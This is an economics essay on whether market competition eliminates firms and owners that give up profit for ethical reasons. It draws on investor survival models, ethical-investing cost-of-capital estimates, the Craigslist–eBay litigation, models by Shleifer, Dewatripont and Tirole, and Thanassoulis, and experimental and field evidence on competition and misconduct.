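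In a typical run, the loss-averse investor loses less than 30% of their initial share of wealth in 50 years and still has more than half of it after 100. This implies a gap in growth rates of at most about 1.1 percentage points a year. Prices can change sooner, because a loss-averse investor with less wealth may stop buying stocks. In one calibration, the loss-averse investor starts with 90% of the wealth, and stocks have to return about seven times as much above the safe rate as they would without this investor. This multiple falls to 3.4 after 50 years.

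Small differences in patience matter more than loss aversion. If the loss-averse investor's discount factor is only 2% higher than the other investor's, the loss-averse one takes over the market instead. Being somewhat more willing to postpone consumption when returns are good has the same effect. Nobody can measure patience to within 2%, so the calibrations are better evidence that selection is slow than they are for any prediction about which investor survives.

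### Mistakes and scruples

A noise trader is wrong about what an investment will pay, whereas an ethical owner may know exactly what it will pay and accept a lower return. The survival index includes no penalty for this choice if the owner's beliefs are accurate. But the index is based on the assumption that people want wealth only to consume. Money given up for ethical reasons works like additional spending, so forgoing 1% of wealth every year has the same effect on survival as a discount factor that is 1% lower. This is half the effect of believing that an event has a probability of 0.6 when the true probability is 0.5, and greater patience can offset either one.

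A noise trader in a complete market faces a danger that the ethical owner does not. Other investors can take the opposite side of every mistaken bet, so a large enough mistake can cost nearly everything within a few years. Nobody can use an owner's scruples to draw them into a losing bet on future events. The owner loses only the profit on the conduct that the scruple rules out, and this loss stays the same size however many clever investors are watching. (Rivals may still take the business, which is a separate danger that has nothing to do with beliefs.)

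The ways noise traders come out ahead mostly do not apply to ethical owners either. In the 1990 model, noise traders earn a return for bearing a risk that their own unpredictable opinions create, and a fixed, publicly known rule creates no such risk. The 1991 result would help ethical owners only if they also held riskier portfolios than other cautious investors. The result for incomplete markets could apply to some ethical owners. If a family overestimates the prospects of its ethical business and nobody can bet against the business, the family may save more and outlast owners who judge the same prospects correctly.

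A noise trader who keeps losing money also has reason to suspect a mistake and correct it, whereas an ethical owner who expected the loss from the start has no new evidence against the rule. The owner may still give up the rule under pressure. Otherwise, the market can reduce the owner's influence only by shifting wealth to others, at a speed that depends on how much faster their wealth grows. The closest comparison is Easley and Yang's loss-averse investor, who also knows the odds and turns down profitable investments because of how it feels to hold them.

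## Who keeps a less profitable firm funded

Friedman allowed one exception to his argument, writing that a business that does not maximize its returns "can be kept in existence only by the addition of resources from the outside." The side-street baker who makes 3% can stay open without outside money, but would need it to grow as fast as a rival who makes 6%. If both reinvest everything, the baker would need $15,000 in the first year and more in each later year. Some founders who do not maximize profit, like those in Dutta and Radner's model, can still pay investors the market return because their projects are good enough. The baker cannot, so the baker's backers must either be wrong about the return or be willing to accept less.

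### Investors who want only returns

In the first version of Blume and Easley's model, owners can invest only in their own firms. The second version adds a capital market, where people can lend to each other and invest in any firm. If everyone forecasts returns correctly and cares only about returns, all the money goes to the firms with the highest return. A less profitable firm then never opens, provided that somebody else uses the same technology to maximize profit. Blume and Easley don't count this as selection, because investors reject the weaker firms before those firms open.

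A less profitable firm can get funding if investors disagree about its prospects, and competition then acts on its backers rather than on the firm. In one example, Blume and Easley add a third firm to their bread firm and butter firm, and it makes 20% less than the butter firm from the same input. One investor always expects the prices that would hold if everybody forecast correctly. The other puts 87.5% of their savings into the bread firm and the rest into the third firm.

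The second investor wastes money every year but usually survives. The first investor believes that bread and butter pay equally well, and so doesn't move money when one pays more. If too much of the first investor's money is in butter, bread becomes scarce and expensive. Once a dollar in the bread firm brings in about 7% more than a dollar in the butter firm, the extra return on the second investor's large stake in bread makes up for the waste. Unless the first investor starts with more than 99.94% of the wealth, the second investor's share keeps moving between about 29% and 62%. The wasteful firm keeps receiving between 4% and 8% of all investment.

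Blume and Easley chose the first investor's habits to produce this result, and they note that other habits would let that investor win. An investor who forecast correctly even while others made mistakes would also win if all were equally patient and had logarithmic utility. But this investor would have to anticipate everyone else's errors, which Blume and Easley find implausible. They conclude that the market selection hypothesis holds even less well with capital markets than with retained earnings alone. The example shows that mistaken funding can last indefinitely, but not how often it does.

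### Investors who accept less

Ethical investors can keep a constrained firm going without making any mistake. Doing so slows the growth of their wealth, but much less if they diversify. Suppose a backer keeps a tenth of their wealth in businesses that return 3%, like the side-street bakery, and the rest in businesses that return 6%, for an overall return of 5.7%. If this backer and other investors, who earn 6%, all reinvest everything, the backer's share of wealth takes about 775 years to fall from half to a tenth. The same fall took 77 years for the baker, whose wealth was all in the bakery. A pension fund that receives new contributions every month may not shrink at all.

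Ethical investors can also affect firms they have never dealt with, by changing the cost of capital, the return a firm has to offer to attract investors. *The Effect of Green Investment on Corporate Behavior* (Heinkel, Kraus and Zechner, 2001) models investors who refuse to own polluting companies. The remaining investors must then hold more of the polluters' shares than they would like, which concentrates their risk. They accept this only if the shares are cheaper, and a lower price for the same profits means the polluters are offering a higher return.

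Suppose a polluting mill earns $6 million a year. It is worth $100 million if investors require a 6% return, but only $95.2 million if they require 6.3%. Its owners would gain by cleaning up the mill for less than $4.8 million. Heinkel and colleagues calculated, on assumptions they considered reasonable, that green investors would need to hold more than 20% of all funds before any polluter found cleaning up worthwhile. They put the actual share at 10% or less.

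In *Sustainable Investing in Equilibrium* (2021), Lubos Pástor, Robert Stambaugh and Lucian Taylor model investors who value owning some companies more than others but don't boycott any. A company's cost of capital changes by the return that investors would give up to own it, averaged across investors and weighted by wealth. If people with a quarter of all wealth would accept a return one percentage point lower from a firm with a certain ethical rule, and nobody else cares, the firm's cost of capital drops by a quarter of a percentage point.

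The spread of ethical tastes among investors makes past returns hard to interpret. A share that earns $6 a year is worth $100 when investors want a 6% return and about $104 when they want 5.75%. People who already own the share gain from the rise in price, which can make ethical investing look more profitable, but anyone who buys afterwards gets the lower return.

The best-known evidence comes from companies that many investors have long avoided. In *The Price of Sin* (2009), Harrison Hong and Marcin Kacperczyk found that American alcohol, tobacco and gambling shares returned roughly three percentage points a year more than comparable shares. Pension funds and similar institutions, which are sensitive to social norms, owned less of these companies. The difference is as large as the baker's return gap, but Hong and Kacperczyk also point to the risk of lawsuits, for which even investors without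 scruples would want a higher return. Being shunned therefore probably explains only part of the difference.

### Half a basis point

Berk and van Binsbergen (2023), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, calculated how much a boycott by ethical investors should raise the return on the shares they avoid:

extra return ≈ *M* × *V* × (*s* ÷ (1 − *s*)) × (1 − *ρ*²)

*M* is the extra return investors want for holding shares instead of a safe asset, *V* is the avoided companies' share of the stock market, and *s* is the fraction of wealth ethical investors own. The term *s* ÷ (1 − *s*) is the proportion by which other investors must increase their holdings of the avoided shares. If ethical investors own a fifth of the wealth, the others must hold a quarter more. The last term contains *ρ*, the correlation between the returns on avoided shares and other shares. When the two move closely together,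 an investor with too many oil shares can offset most of the risk by holding fewer other shares.

Berk and van Binsbergen used the FTSE4Good index, a list of American companies that meet certain ethical standards, to decide which shares ethical investors avoid. That gave *V* = 27% and *ρ* = 0.93. The fraction of mutual fund money in funds with social or environmental criteria, *s*, was 2%. With *M* = 6%, the extra return is 0.44 basis points (0.0044 percentage points).

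The next table applies the formula to larger groups of ethical investors. Its last column shows how much less profit a firm on the approved list worth $100 million could earn each year and still satisfy its shareholders.

| Ethical investors' share of wealth | Difference in cost of capital | Yearly profit the firm can forgo |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.44 basis points | $4,400 |
| 20% | 5.5 basis points | $55,000 |
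| 33% | 10.6 basis points | $106,000 |
| 50% | 22 basis points | $220,000 |
| 82% | 100 basis points | $1,000,000 |

The third row uses the highest estimate of *s* that Berk and van Binsbergen found, which came from industry groups that promote this kind of investing. Ethical investors would need about 93% of all wealth to make up for the baker's gap of three percentage points.

In a study of companies that joined or left the FTSE4Good index between 2002 and 2021, joining raised the share price by 0.24%, too little to distinguish from chance. Spread over 25 years, for example, that would be a difference of about one basis point a year.

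Half a basis point is hard to reconcile with Hong and Kacperczyk's three percentage points. The estimates may differ partly because the two studies look at different companies. Large institutions have avoided tobacco for decades, whereas the companies outside FTSE4Good make up more than a quarter of the market and include many that few investors would refuse to own.

The formula also assumes that other investors will readily buy whatever ethical investors sell. Many funds' mandates restrict what they may hold, so prices may have to move further before anyone buys. Philippe van der Beck argued in 2021 that money flowing into sustainable funds has moved share prices considerably for this reason. Lending may work differently. Sudheer Chava reported in 2014 that banks charged higher interest to companies with environmental problems. A small firm with one bank and no listed shares can't replace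 a reluctant lender as easily as a large company replaces a shareholder, and a single sympathetic lender can help it far more than the formula suggests.

Another reply is that shareholders can influence a firm without changing its cost of capital. Berk and van Binsbergen advise ethical investors to buy shares and use their votes. One of them told the Stanford Graduate School of Business that selling was, "if anything", likely to make matters worse, since the buyer will probably care less. Kahn, Matsusaka and Shu (2026) found that companies cut their carbon emissions when environmentally minded public pension funds owned more of their shares. The funds did not seem to achieve this through shareholder proposals or votes against directors, so Kahn and colleagues suggest that managers may try to do what their shareholders want. Lower emissions don't necessarily mean lower profits, so it is unclear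 how much profit these managers would give up. The finding suggests that sympathetic shareholders help a constrained firm mainly by keeping their shares.

### When somebody buys the firm

Suppose the bakery at the station has outside shareholders. It earns $35,000 a year with its flour policy and could earn $50,000 without it. At a normal return of 6%, the bakery is worth about $583,000 with the policy and $833,000 without it, so a buyer who drops the policy gains about $250,000. A takeover can end the policy within months, while rivals reinvesting their profits would take decades to reduce the bakery to a small share of the market.

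Takeovers are expensive, which protects firms whose policies cost little. If a buyer has to pay 20% more than the bakery's current value, including legal fees, the purchase is worthwhile only if the policy costs more than a sixth of the profit the bakery could earn without it, or about $8,300 a year.

A buyer also needs enough votes to replace the people in charge. If one family owns 60% of the shares and refuses to sell, nobody can take over the firm, however much they offer. Dual-class shares let founders keep control with a smaller stake. If the founders' shares carry ten votes each and everyone else's carry one, founders with 10% of the shares have 53% of the votes. This protects a less profitable firm only while the founders keep their shares and are willing to forgo profit on principle, and their heirs may not do either.

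Some owners give control to an organization that will outlive them. A foundation, which has no owners, can hold most of a company's votes under a charter that forbids it to sell them. In a worker cooperative, each member usually has one vote and typically cannot sell their membership to an outsider, so a buyer has to persuade the members to give up the cooperative. A benefit corporation offers weaker protection. Its directors must consider a stated public purpose, but its shareholders can still sell to someone who votes to change that purpose.

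Firms with unusual owners do not seem especially likely to fail. Steen Thomsen and colleagues reported in 2018 that Danish companies owned by foundations survived longer than other Danish companies and borrowed less. Gabriel Burdín (2014) compared worker cooperatives in Uruguay with conventional firms, excluding the smallest businesses, and found that the cooperatives were roughly 30% less likely to close at any given age.

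These comparisons count against the idea that a firm needs profit-seeking shareholders to stay in business, but they don't show that the form of ownership caused the difference. Founders tend to leave a company to a foundation after it has succeeded, so the foundation starts with a strong firm. Cooperative members may accept lower pay in a bad year to save their jobs, which gives the firm a way to cut costs that its competitors lack. Also, neither study selected firms that give up profit for ethical reasons.

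### Craigslist

Craigslist, an American classifieds website, passed up profit it could have made and still lasted. Craig Newmark started it in 1995 as an email list of events in San Francisco. A source familiar with the company told Fortune (2014) that it had been profitable since at least 1999. According to Chandler (2010), in *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark*, the company had about 34 employees and ran the most-used classifieds site in the United States. It charged only for job advertisements in some cities and apartment listings in New York, and it sold no advertising space to other companies.

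Newmark and the chief executive, James Buckmaster, owned most of the shares. The third shareholder, Phillip Knowlton, began demanding in 2002 that the site charge for more of its services, and later threatened to sell his shares to a competitor. In 2004 the online auction company eBay bought his 28.4% stake. It paid $16 million to Knowlton and $8 million each to Newmark and Buckmaster, who had to agree to give eBay certain rights. eBay had hoped to buy the whole company, but the two men would not sell, and their majority was enough to keep control.

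The agreement allowed eBay to compete with Craigslist, and in 2007 it launched its own classifieds site in the United States, Kijiji. According to *Corporate Purposes in a Free Enterprise System*, a comment on the case in the Yale Law Journal, eBay had used its seat on the board to obtain confidential data for the project. Newmark and Buckmaster asked eBay to sell its shares. When it refused, they used their control of the board to take three measures against it:

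- They adopted a poison pill, a plan that lets existing shareholders buy new shares cheaply if someone acquires too large a stake. This restricted eBay from buying more shares and made it hard to sell its own as a single block.
- They staggered the election of directors, so that shareholders no longer filled all three seats at once and eBay could not choose a director by itself.
- They offered one new share for every five to any shareholder who gave Craigslist the first right to buy their shares. Both men accepted and eBay declined, which reduced its stake to 24.9%, just below the 25% it would have needed to elect a director under the old rules.

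eBay sued in Delaware, where Craigslist was incorporated. William Chandler, the judge, cancelled the poison pill and the share issue but let the staggered board stand. Voss (2010), in *The eBay Decision*, notes that no Delaware court had previously ruled on a private company's poison pill.

Newmark and Buckmaster argued that the poison pill would protect Craigslist's culture of public service after their deaths, when eBay might buy shares from their heirs. Chandler rejected this argument, finding that they had really wanted to punish eBay for competing and had not shown how the culture benefited shareholders. He ruled that directors of a for-profit company may not use a poison pill to defend a strategy that openly refuses to maximize shareholders' wealth. Because Newmark and Buckmaster had chosen a for-profit corporate form and accepted millions of dollars from eBay, he wrote, they owed eBay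 an effort to make its shares more valuable.

The ruling did not order Craigslist to charge for more advertisements. Chandler observed that the two men could preserve the culture for as long as they held a majority, and that nobody could have objected if they had been the only shareholders. He also repeated the usual rule that courts do not second-guess directors who reasonably believe that good wages or gifts to charity will eventually benefit shareholders. Directors who admit that they expect no such benefit are in a weaker position, at least once they have taken money from an investor who wants a return. The Yale comment accepts that the pill had to be struck down but criticizes the court for treating a refusal to maximize shareholder value as an improper motive. The dispute ended in 2015, when Craigslist bought back eBay's shares (Rao, 2015, *eBay sells a coveted prize back to Craigslist,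 ending long legal tussle*).

Craigslist had exceptional advantages. People placed advertisements there because so many others read them, and a newcomer could not easily attract as many readers. It also had very low costs and no need to raise capital. Nobody knows how much profit it gave up, and some of its restraint may even have been profitable, since Chandler thought the free advertisements attracted the people that employers and estate agents paid to reach.

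AIM Group's *Craigslist revenue rebounds; traffic slide continues* (2022) estimated Craigslist's revenue at $660 million in 2021, or about $13 million per employee, down from a peak of $1 billion. A later report, AIM Group's *Craigslist revenue, traffic drops again*, put revenue at $302 million, 70% below its 2018 level, though Craigslist still ranked first among general classifieds sites in the United States. If Craigslist had needed to satisfy outside investors, they would probably have demanded new fees or a sale long before revenue fell that far.

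## How competition changes the conduct of firms that survive

An ethical rule can disappear from a market without any firm closing, shrinking or changing hands, if the owners who follow it give it up. Counting the surviving firms would not reveal this change. The side-street baker could double the bakery's profit by switching to the cheaper flour next week, while a rival reinvesting its profits would need 77 years to reduce the baker's share of the market to a tenth. If the baker ever switches, it will probably be long before then.

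An owner can make more money by dropping a costly rule whether competition is weak or strong. Economists disagree about whether stronger competition makes owners more likely to drop such a rule.

### Ethics as something owners buy

In *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, Shleifer (2004) assumes that owners value ethical conduct and that it is a normal good, meaning people want more of it when their income rises. If some firms cut costs by behaving unethically, the market price falls, and so do the other owners' incomes. Those owners then behave less ethically too, so unethical conduct spreads even though nobody has become greedier.

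He applies this to child labour, corruption, executive pay, manipulated company accounts and the commercial ventures of universities. Corruption comes in two forms. An official may demand extra money for a permit that a firm is entitled to, which raises the firm's costs and gives it a reason to complain. Or the official may take money to let the firm off a tax or tariff it owes. Competition spreads this second form because it lowers the firm's costs, and neither side has a reason to report it since both gain.

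Suppose flour importers owe a tariff of $10 a sack, but a customs official will ignore it for a bribe of $4 a sack. An honest importer who sells 10,000 sacks a year and makes $80,000 could make $140,000 by paying bribes. Once enough importers pay them, competition among those importers lowers the price of flour by $6 a sack. The honest importer now makes $20,000, and one who pays bribes makes $80,000. Honesty still costs $60,000 a year, but that is now 75% of what the importer could earn, up from 43%. On Shleifer's assumption, some importers who used to be honest will now start to bribe.

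Officials face competition as well. In some countries, senior officials auction off the posts that bring in the most bribes, and an honest candidate can't afford to bid. This is closer to the selection Alchian described than to a change in how officials behave, since the auction determines who gets the job.

Shleifer doubts that moral appeals can do much against competitive pressure unless firms have rents to spend. Protesters can persuade Nike not to employ children because its brand earns it more than the normal return. A subcontractor with no brand, competing on price to make the same shoes, has no extra profit to give up. Shleifer is almost as pessimistic about regulation where the state is weak.

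But he expects competition to improve conduct in the long run. It drives innovation and growth, and richer societies spend more on ethical conduct, both privately and by enforcing laws. Their views of what is ethical also tend to become less tribal. This may well be true of societies, but it does little to help an honest importer who has to live on $20,000 in the meantime. Under free entry, growth doesn't restore owners' rents either, so it has to improve conduct mostly through customers, voters and a general rise in living standards.

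Shleifer illustrates his argument with examples but doesn't measure how much ethical conduct owners give up when their incomes fall. Thanassoulis (2023), in *Competition and Misconduct*, calls it debatable whether wealthier people are more ethical. Shleifer's argument rests on the somewhat weaker assumption that the same owner becomes less generous after losing income.

### The replacement excuse

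Some owners justify harmful conduct without mentioning their income. They argue that refusing would be pointless because a competitor would do the same thing anyway. Arms exporters use this replacement excuse to defend selling to dictators, and farmers who keep animals in cages use it when they point to cheaper imported meat.

Dewatripont and Tirole (2023), in *The Morality of Markets*, identify three premises behind the excuse, which are that the supplier has scruples, that the supplier judges conduct by its consequences, and that customers reward bad behavior. Customers may do this because somebody else bears the harm, as when an official awards a contract in return for a bribe. They may be giving in to a craving they will regret, like a patient who wants opioids. Or they may believe a misleading advertisement.

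The excuse that a competitor would do the same harm anyway applies only to customers who would actually switch. If a doctor stops overprescribing opioids and one patient in ten leaves for a laxer doctor, the refusal does nothing for that patient, but it still protects the other nine. Dewatripont and Tirole model how this balance changes when customers switch more easily.

### Why tougher competition may change nothing

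In the model, each supplier chooses a price and a level of ethical conduct, *a*. More ethical conduct may raise the cost of each unit, *c*(*a*), and may make the product less attractive to customers by an amount worth *φ*(*a*) dollars. The owner wants both profit and good consequences:

owner's satisfaction = (price − *c*(*a*)) × units sold + *α* × social benefit

Here *α* is the weight the owner puts on a dollar of social benefit compared with a dollar of profit. The social benefit grows in proportion to the number of units, so an owner cares twice as much about misleading two customers as about misleading one.

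Suppose a shop sells a herbal sleeping pill with a label that exaggerates what the pill does. Customers would pay $2 less per bottle if the label were honest, and the owner would give up $3 to avoid misleading one customer. The owner can print an honest label, cut the price by $2 and keep every customer. The change is worthwhile however many customers the shop has, because the owner loses $2 on each bottle but values not misleading the buyer at $3. An owner who would give up only $1 keeps the misleading label, regardless of the number of customers.

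The general condition comes from the same step. The owner raises *a* slightly and adjusts the price so that no customer wants to leave. Profit per unit falls by the extra cost plus the price cut, and the owner's conscience gains *α* times the extra social benefit per unit, *W*(*a*). The number of units multiplies both sides and cancels out. The best level of conduct is where

*α* × *W*′(*a*) = *c*′(*a*) + *φ*′(*a*)

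Each prime means the change caused by a small increase in *a*. The formula doesn't include the number of rivals or how readily customers switch, so Dewatripont and Tirole call this an irrelevance result.

An honest shop loses more customers when it has more rivals, but each lost customer is also worth less, so the total loss can stay the same. If a shop loses 5% of its customers for every dollar it adds to the price, its most profitable margin is $20 a bottle. An honest label at the old price has the same effect as a $2 price rise, so the shop loses 10% of its customers at $20 each, or $2 per original customer. With tougher competition, the shop loses 25% of its customers for every extra dollar, and its most profitable margin is $4. The honest label now loses it half of its customers at $4 each, which is again $2 per original customer.

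The result holds even without the excuse that rivals would replace any output a firm withheld. It also holds for owners who care only about the harm their own firms cause, and in Cournot competition, where rivals don't replace the output that a scrupulous firm withholds.

The model's conclusion differs from Shleifer's mainly because they treat income differently. In the model, the owner will give up $3 to avoid misleading a customer whether the shop makes $200,000 a year or $20,000. Shleifer would expect the poorer owner to give up less, perhaps only $1.50, and therefore to keep the misleading label. The irrelevance result shows that competition doesn't raise the owner's cost per customer of behaving ethically, but it doesn't rule out that competition makes owners less willing to pay that cost.

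### When the owner can no longer afford it

Competition reduces the temptation to mislead customers, because each one brings in less profit, but it also leaves the owner less money to resist with. If a sleeping-pill shop has to cut its price by $2 to stay honest, it still makes $18 a bottle when the usual margin is $20, and $2 when the margin is $4. If competition lowers the usual margin to $1, the honest shop loses $1 on each bottle. The owner might gladly accept that loss, but a shop without wealthy backers can't sustain it.

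The owner can still compromise, for example by removing only the worst exaggerations. At a margin of $1, the shop can afford to make its product about a dollar less attractive than its rivals', but at a margin of ten cents, only about ten cents less. Dewatripont and Tirole prove that when customers reward bad conduct and competition becomes extremely intense, all suppliers end up behaving like the least ethical profit-seeking one, even if none of them leaves the market.

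This exception matters more here than the main result. A constrained firm is by definition more scrupulous than at least some of its rivals, and the irrelevance result applies to it only while the difference between them is small compared with the profit margin. The model also leaves out overheads. If $3 of the $4 margin goes on rent and staff, the shop runs into trouble at a level of competition that is harmless in the model.

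Non-profits set prices to cover their costs, so they have no profit margin to give up. In the model, a market served only by non-profits can have very high ethical standards until a single profit-seeking firm enters. If competition is intense, the non-profits then have to lower their standards almost to the newcomer's or lose nearly all their customers.

Dewatripont and Tirole cite a 2005 study by Richard Arnould, Marianne Bertrand and Kevin Hallock as some evidence that competition changes how surviving firms behave. It found that American non-profit hospitals facing more competition from for-profit hospitals tied managers' pay and jobs more closely to financial results. The study looked at how hospitals treated managers, so it is only indirect evidence about how they treated patients.

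The race to the bottom concerns owners' ethics, but the ethics of workers and investors also matter. If workers accept lower wages from an honest firm, or investors accept lower returns, honesty costs every firm less, including one whose owner cares only about profit. Intense competition doesn't remove this support from workers and investors.

A firm's conduct also depends on how it pays its managers. In the model, a manager who receives half of the profit gives twice as much weight to ethical concerns, relative to profit, as one who receives all of it. Dewatripont and Tirole connect this with a 2021 study of American nursing homes by Atul Gupta and colleagues, who found that private equity ownership increased the short-term death rate of patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, by 10%. Private equity funds usually give managers a large share of the gains. If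 that explains the deaths, a constrained firm may need to pay as much attention to its bonus scheme as it does to its competitors.

### When prices can't fall

The sleeping-pill shop avoids losing customers by cutting its price. If a regulator fixes the margin at $20 while customers have become quick to switch, a shop that labels its pills honestly loses half of its customers at $20 each, or $10 per original customer, far more than the $3 the owner would give up. With fixed prices and customers who reward bad behavior, more competition therefore makes conduct worse, and so does a higher fixed price. If customers reward good behavior, more competition improves conduct.

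The irrelevance result can also fail if ethical conduct has a fixed cost. Suppose an annual audit of suppliers costs $10,000. A firm that sells 10,000 units pays $1 per unit for the audit, but if new competitors take half of its sales, it pays $2 per unit.

An owner may also object to an act itself, however many people it affects. Suppose the owner of the sleeping-pill shop would pay up to $3,000 a year to avoid being a liar, and honesty costs the shop $2 a bottle. If each customer buys one bottle a year, the owner will stay honest with 1,000 customers, at a cost of $2,000, but not with 2,000, at a cost of $4,000. New firms that take some of the shop's customers therefore make it easier for this owner to stay honest. Dewatripont and Tirole accept that competition can push such owners toward or away from the act they object to. A constrained firm's flat prohibition looks more like this owner's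 objection than like one that grows with each customer misled, so the irrelevance result may not apply to the firm even when prices are flexible.

### Having something to lose

Thanassoulis adds the risk of getting caught. In his model, firms set prices, customers choose a firm, and each firm then secretly decides how much to cheat. Finally, a regulator may convict the firm and confiscate some or all of its profit. More cheating makes a conviction more likely.

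Suppose a financial adviser can cheat customers by selling them unsuitable products, and each dollar gained per customer this way causes the adviser guilt worth 80 cents and adds one percentage point to the chance of losing all profit. The adviser then does best by cheating each customer out of $10 minus half the honest profit margin. An adviser with a margin of $20 doesn't cheat, one with $10 cheats each customer out of $5, and one with $2 cheats each out of $9.

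Guilt and the gains from cheating both grow with the number of customers, so the two effects cancel out, as they do in Dewatripont and Tirole's model. But the penalty also depends on the profit margin, because the regulator can take less from a firm that earns little from honest business.

The effect of new competitors on cheating depends on what they do to margins. In what Thanassoulis calls mass markets, existing firms lower their prices to win customers back, and cheating increases. In niche markets, they give up on the customers who are ready to leave and charge the loyal ones more, which raises margins and reduces cheating. He counts credit cards as a niche market because interest rates have stayed far above banks' costs even with hundreds of banks issuing cards. His example of a mass market is British payment protection insurance, which was supposed to cover loan repayments. In 2008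 there were 6,619 firms active in that market. Firms sold many customers policies that were no use to them, and the industry later paid tens of billions of pounds in compensation.

Some kinds of misconduct revolt people immediately, without any calculation of how many customers will suffer. Suppose revulsion replaces guilt in the example, and the adviser would need at least $12,000 to overcome it. With a margin of $2, cheating is worth about $24 per customer after allowing for the risk of conviction. An adviser with 1,000 customers would cheat, but one with 400 would gain only about $9,600 and would not. In this model, firms in a market with many small firms therefore don't cheat, the opposite of what Shleifer would predict.

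This result should be read with caution. Thanassoulis only conjectures that money laundering provokes revulsion and that selling unsuitable products mostly doesn't. His model also assumes that money is worth the same to owners of small and large firms, and that firms can't go bankrupt. An adviser who is about to lose their home may do something they find revolting for less than $12,000.

In the model, when one of two firms in a mass market becomes more ethical, it cheats less and has to charge more. Its rival can then raise its own price, which gives it more to lose from a conviction, so it cheats less too. One firm's restraint therefore improves its competitor's conduct, contrary to the replacement excuse, which assumes that refusing harmful business simply sends it elsewhere. Thanassoulis cites a 2006 study by Chuck Kwok and Solomon Tadesse, who found less corruption among local firms after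 multinational companies entered a market. Multinationals may also bring other changes, such as more attention from the authorities, so we can't conclude from the study that prices were responsible.

### Emissions tests in New York

Vehicle testing is close to the case where theory gives the clearest reason to expect harm from competition. The state fixes the price, and a driver with a polluting car wants it to pass. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, studied 28,001,355 emissions tests at 11,423 private facilities in New York State. Most of these facilities also repair cars, so a satisfied customer can bring in thousands of dollars of later business. The researchers compared pass rates at facilities with more and fewer competitors nearby.

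Inspection facilities with more competitors passed more cars. Each additional competitor, up to the sixth, increased leniency, although later ones mattered less. Facilities with many competitors were also more likely to lose a customer after failing the customer's car. Facilities whose customers were unlikely to leave responded less to competition.

Bennett and colleagues compared two testing methods to check whether drivers in areas with many garages might just have cleaner cars. For cars built before 1996, inspectors measure the exhaust, and they can cheat by making temporary adjustments or testing a different car. From 2004, they tested newer cars by reading their onboard computers. Competition increased leniency most for the cars whose results were easiest to manipulate, a pattern that cleaner cars can't easily explain.

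The study provides stronger evidence for the direction of the effect than for its importance. Earlier studies in California, Mexico and New York estimated that inspectors fraudulently passed between 20% and 50% of the cars that should have failed, but those figures include fraud that would happen even with no competitor nearby.

It also can't fully separate owners who became lenient under competition from those who were lenient from the start. New facilities cheated more than established ones when they faced competition, so some of the effect came from new firms entering the market. Established owners also face pressure, because customers leave after failed tests, and failing a car honestly may send a regular customer to a competitor.

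Competition reduces misconduct when customers or business partners punish it. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* (2023) summarizes a study in which companies under competitive pressure spent more on safety and had lower injury rates. Companies that behaved badly did worse in their markets afterward, but this effect was statistically significant only where they faced competition. These findings don't contradict the New York study, because drivers there had no reason to punish a lenient garage.

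### Mice, markets and repetition

Field studies can't easily measure what owners would do without competition, but experiments can compare the same choice with and without a market. In the best-known experiment, *Morals and Markets* (2013), Armin Falk and Nora Szech offered participants money to let a healthy laboratory mouse die. The laboratory no longer needed the mice and would have killed them without the experiment, but the experimenters paid for a mouse to live out its life if a participant refused the money.

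When participants decided alone, 46% accepted €10 to let a mouse die. In another version of the experiment, a seller with a mouse bargained with a buyer over how to divide €20, which they received only if they let the mouse die. In this version, 72% of sellers agreed to a price of €10 or less, as did 76% in a larger market with nine sellers and seven buyers.

Most of the increase in this experiment, which people often cite as evidence that competition erodes morals, came before sellers had any competition. Moving from a private decision to bargaining with one buyer added 26 percentage points, while adding eight sellers and six buyers added only four.

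Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Yagiz Özdemir later questioned even the first difference. Traders in Falk and Szech's markets made decisions over ten rounds, while participants who decided alone chose only once. When Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir repeated the individual choice too, people became more willing to do harm even without a market. They concluded that repetition, not trade, explained the decline. If this also happens in business, an owner who has to turn down the same profitable but harmful act every week may become more willing to do it, even as a monopolist. A rule that settles the matter in advance, for example in a contract or in the firm's software, might reduce that risk, though the experiment didn't test this.

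Other experiments test parts of the argument separately. Falk, Szech and Thomas Neuber (2020) put participants in groups of eight where a mouse would survive only if all eight refused €10. Many more people took the money than when they alone decided the mouse's fate. Because there was no market, this isolates the replacement excuse or something very close to it. Bartling and Özdemir (2023) found that people relied on the excuse less when a strong social norm condemned the act.

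In a 2015 experiment by Bartling, Roberto Weber and Lan Yao, sellers set their own prices and chose between a cheap product that harmed a third party and a more expensive one that didn't. More competition did not reduce people's concern for the third party. Dewatripont and Tirole see this as support for their theory because sellers could adjust their prices.

Researchers can reach different answers to what sounds like the same question because they design their experiments differently. Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, therefore asked many research teams to design their own experiments on whether competition affects moral behavior. They ran 45 of the designs online and randomly assigned about 18,000 participants to them. Competition made behavior slightly worse on average, by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. If half of the participants would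 behave well without competition, an effect of this size would change the behavior of fewer than five people in a hundred.

The results varied between designs by much more than chance can explain, and this variation was larger than the average effect. Another reasonable design could therefore easily show no harm, or even an improvement. Huber and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from any single design, and this applies both to the experiment with mice and to the experiments that found no harm.

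The small average effect also doesn't show what happens to owners under free entry. Participants in an online experiment give up a little money over a few minutes and keep their savings, so the experiments measure whether competition changes what people are willing to do when they can afford either choice. They don't test the owner in Dewatripont and Tirole's exception, whose preferences stay the same while the money runs out.

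## How fast weaker firms have disappeared in practice

Official records show when shops, factories and banks close, so they can be used to study how quickly weaker firms disappear. Firms in the same industry differ enormously in efficiency. If competition removed the weaker ones quickly, those left would be about equally efficient.

### The gap between plants

Economists usually measure efficiency by total factor productivity, the output a plant gets from a given combination of labour, machinery and materials. According to Syverson's survey *What Determines Productivity?* (2011), in a typical American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile makes 1.92 times as much as a plant at the 10th from the same measured inputs. These industries are narrow, such as the making of saw blades (Syverson, *The Sources and Consequences of Productivity Differences*, 2012).

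If bakeries differed this much and a good one could make a loaf for $3.00, a poor one would need $5.76. Under free entry, an extra ten cents was enough to force a bakery out. It seems that the conditions for that result rarely hold and that the measured gap exaggerates the difference in costs. Factories often sell slightly different products or serve customers who live too far from the next supplier. Measured inputs also leave out a lot, such as workers' skill.

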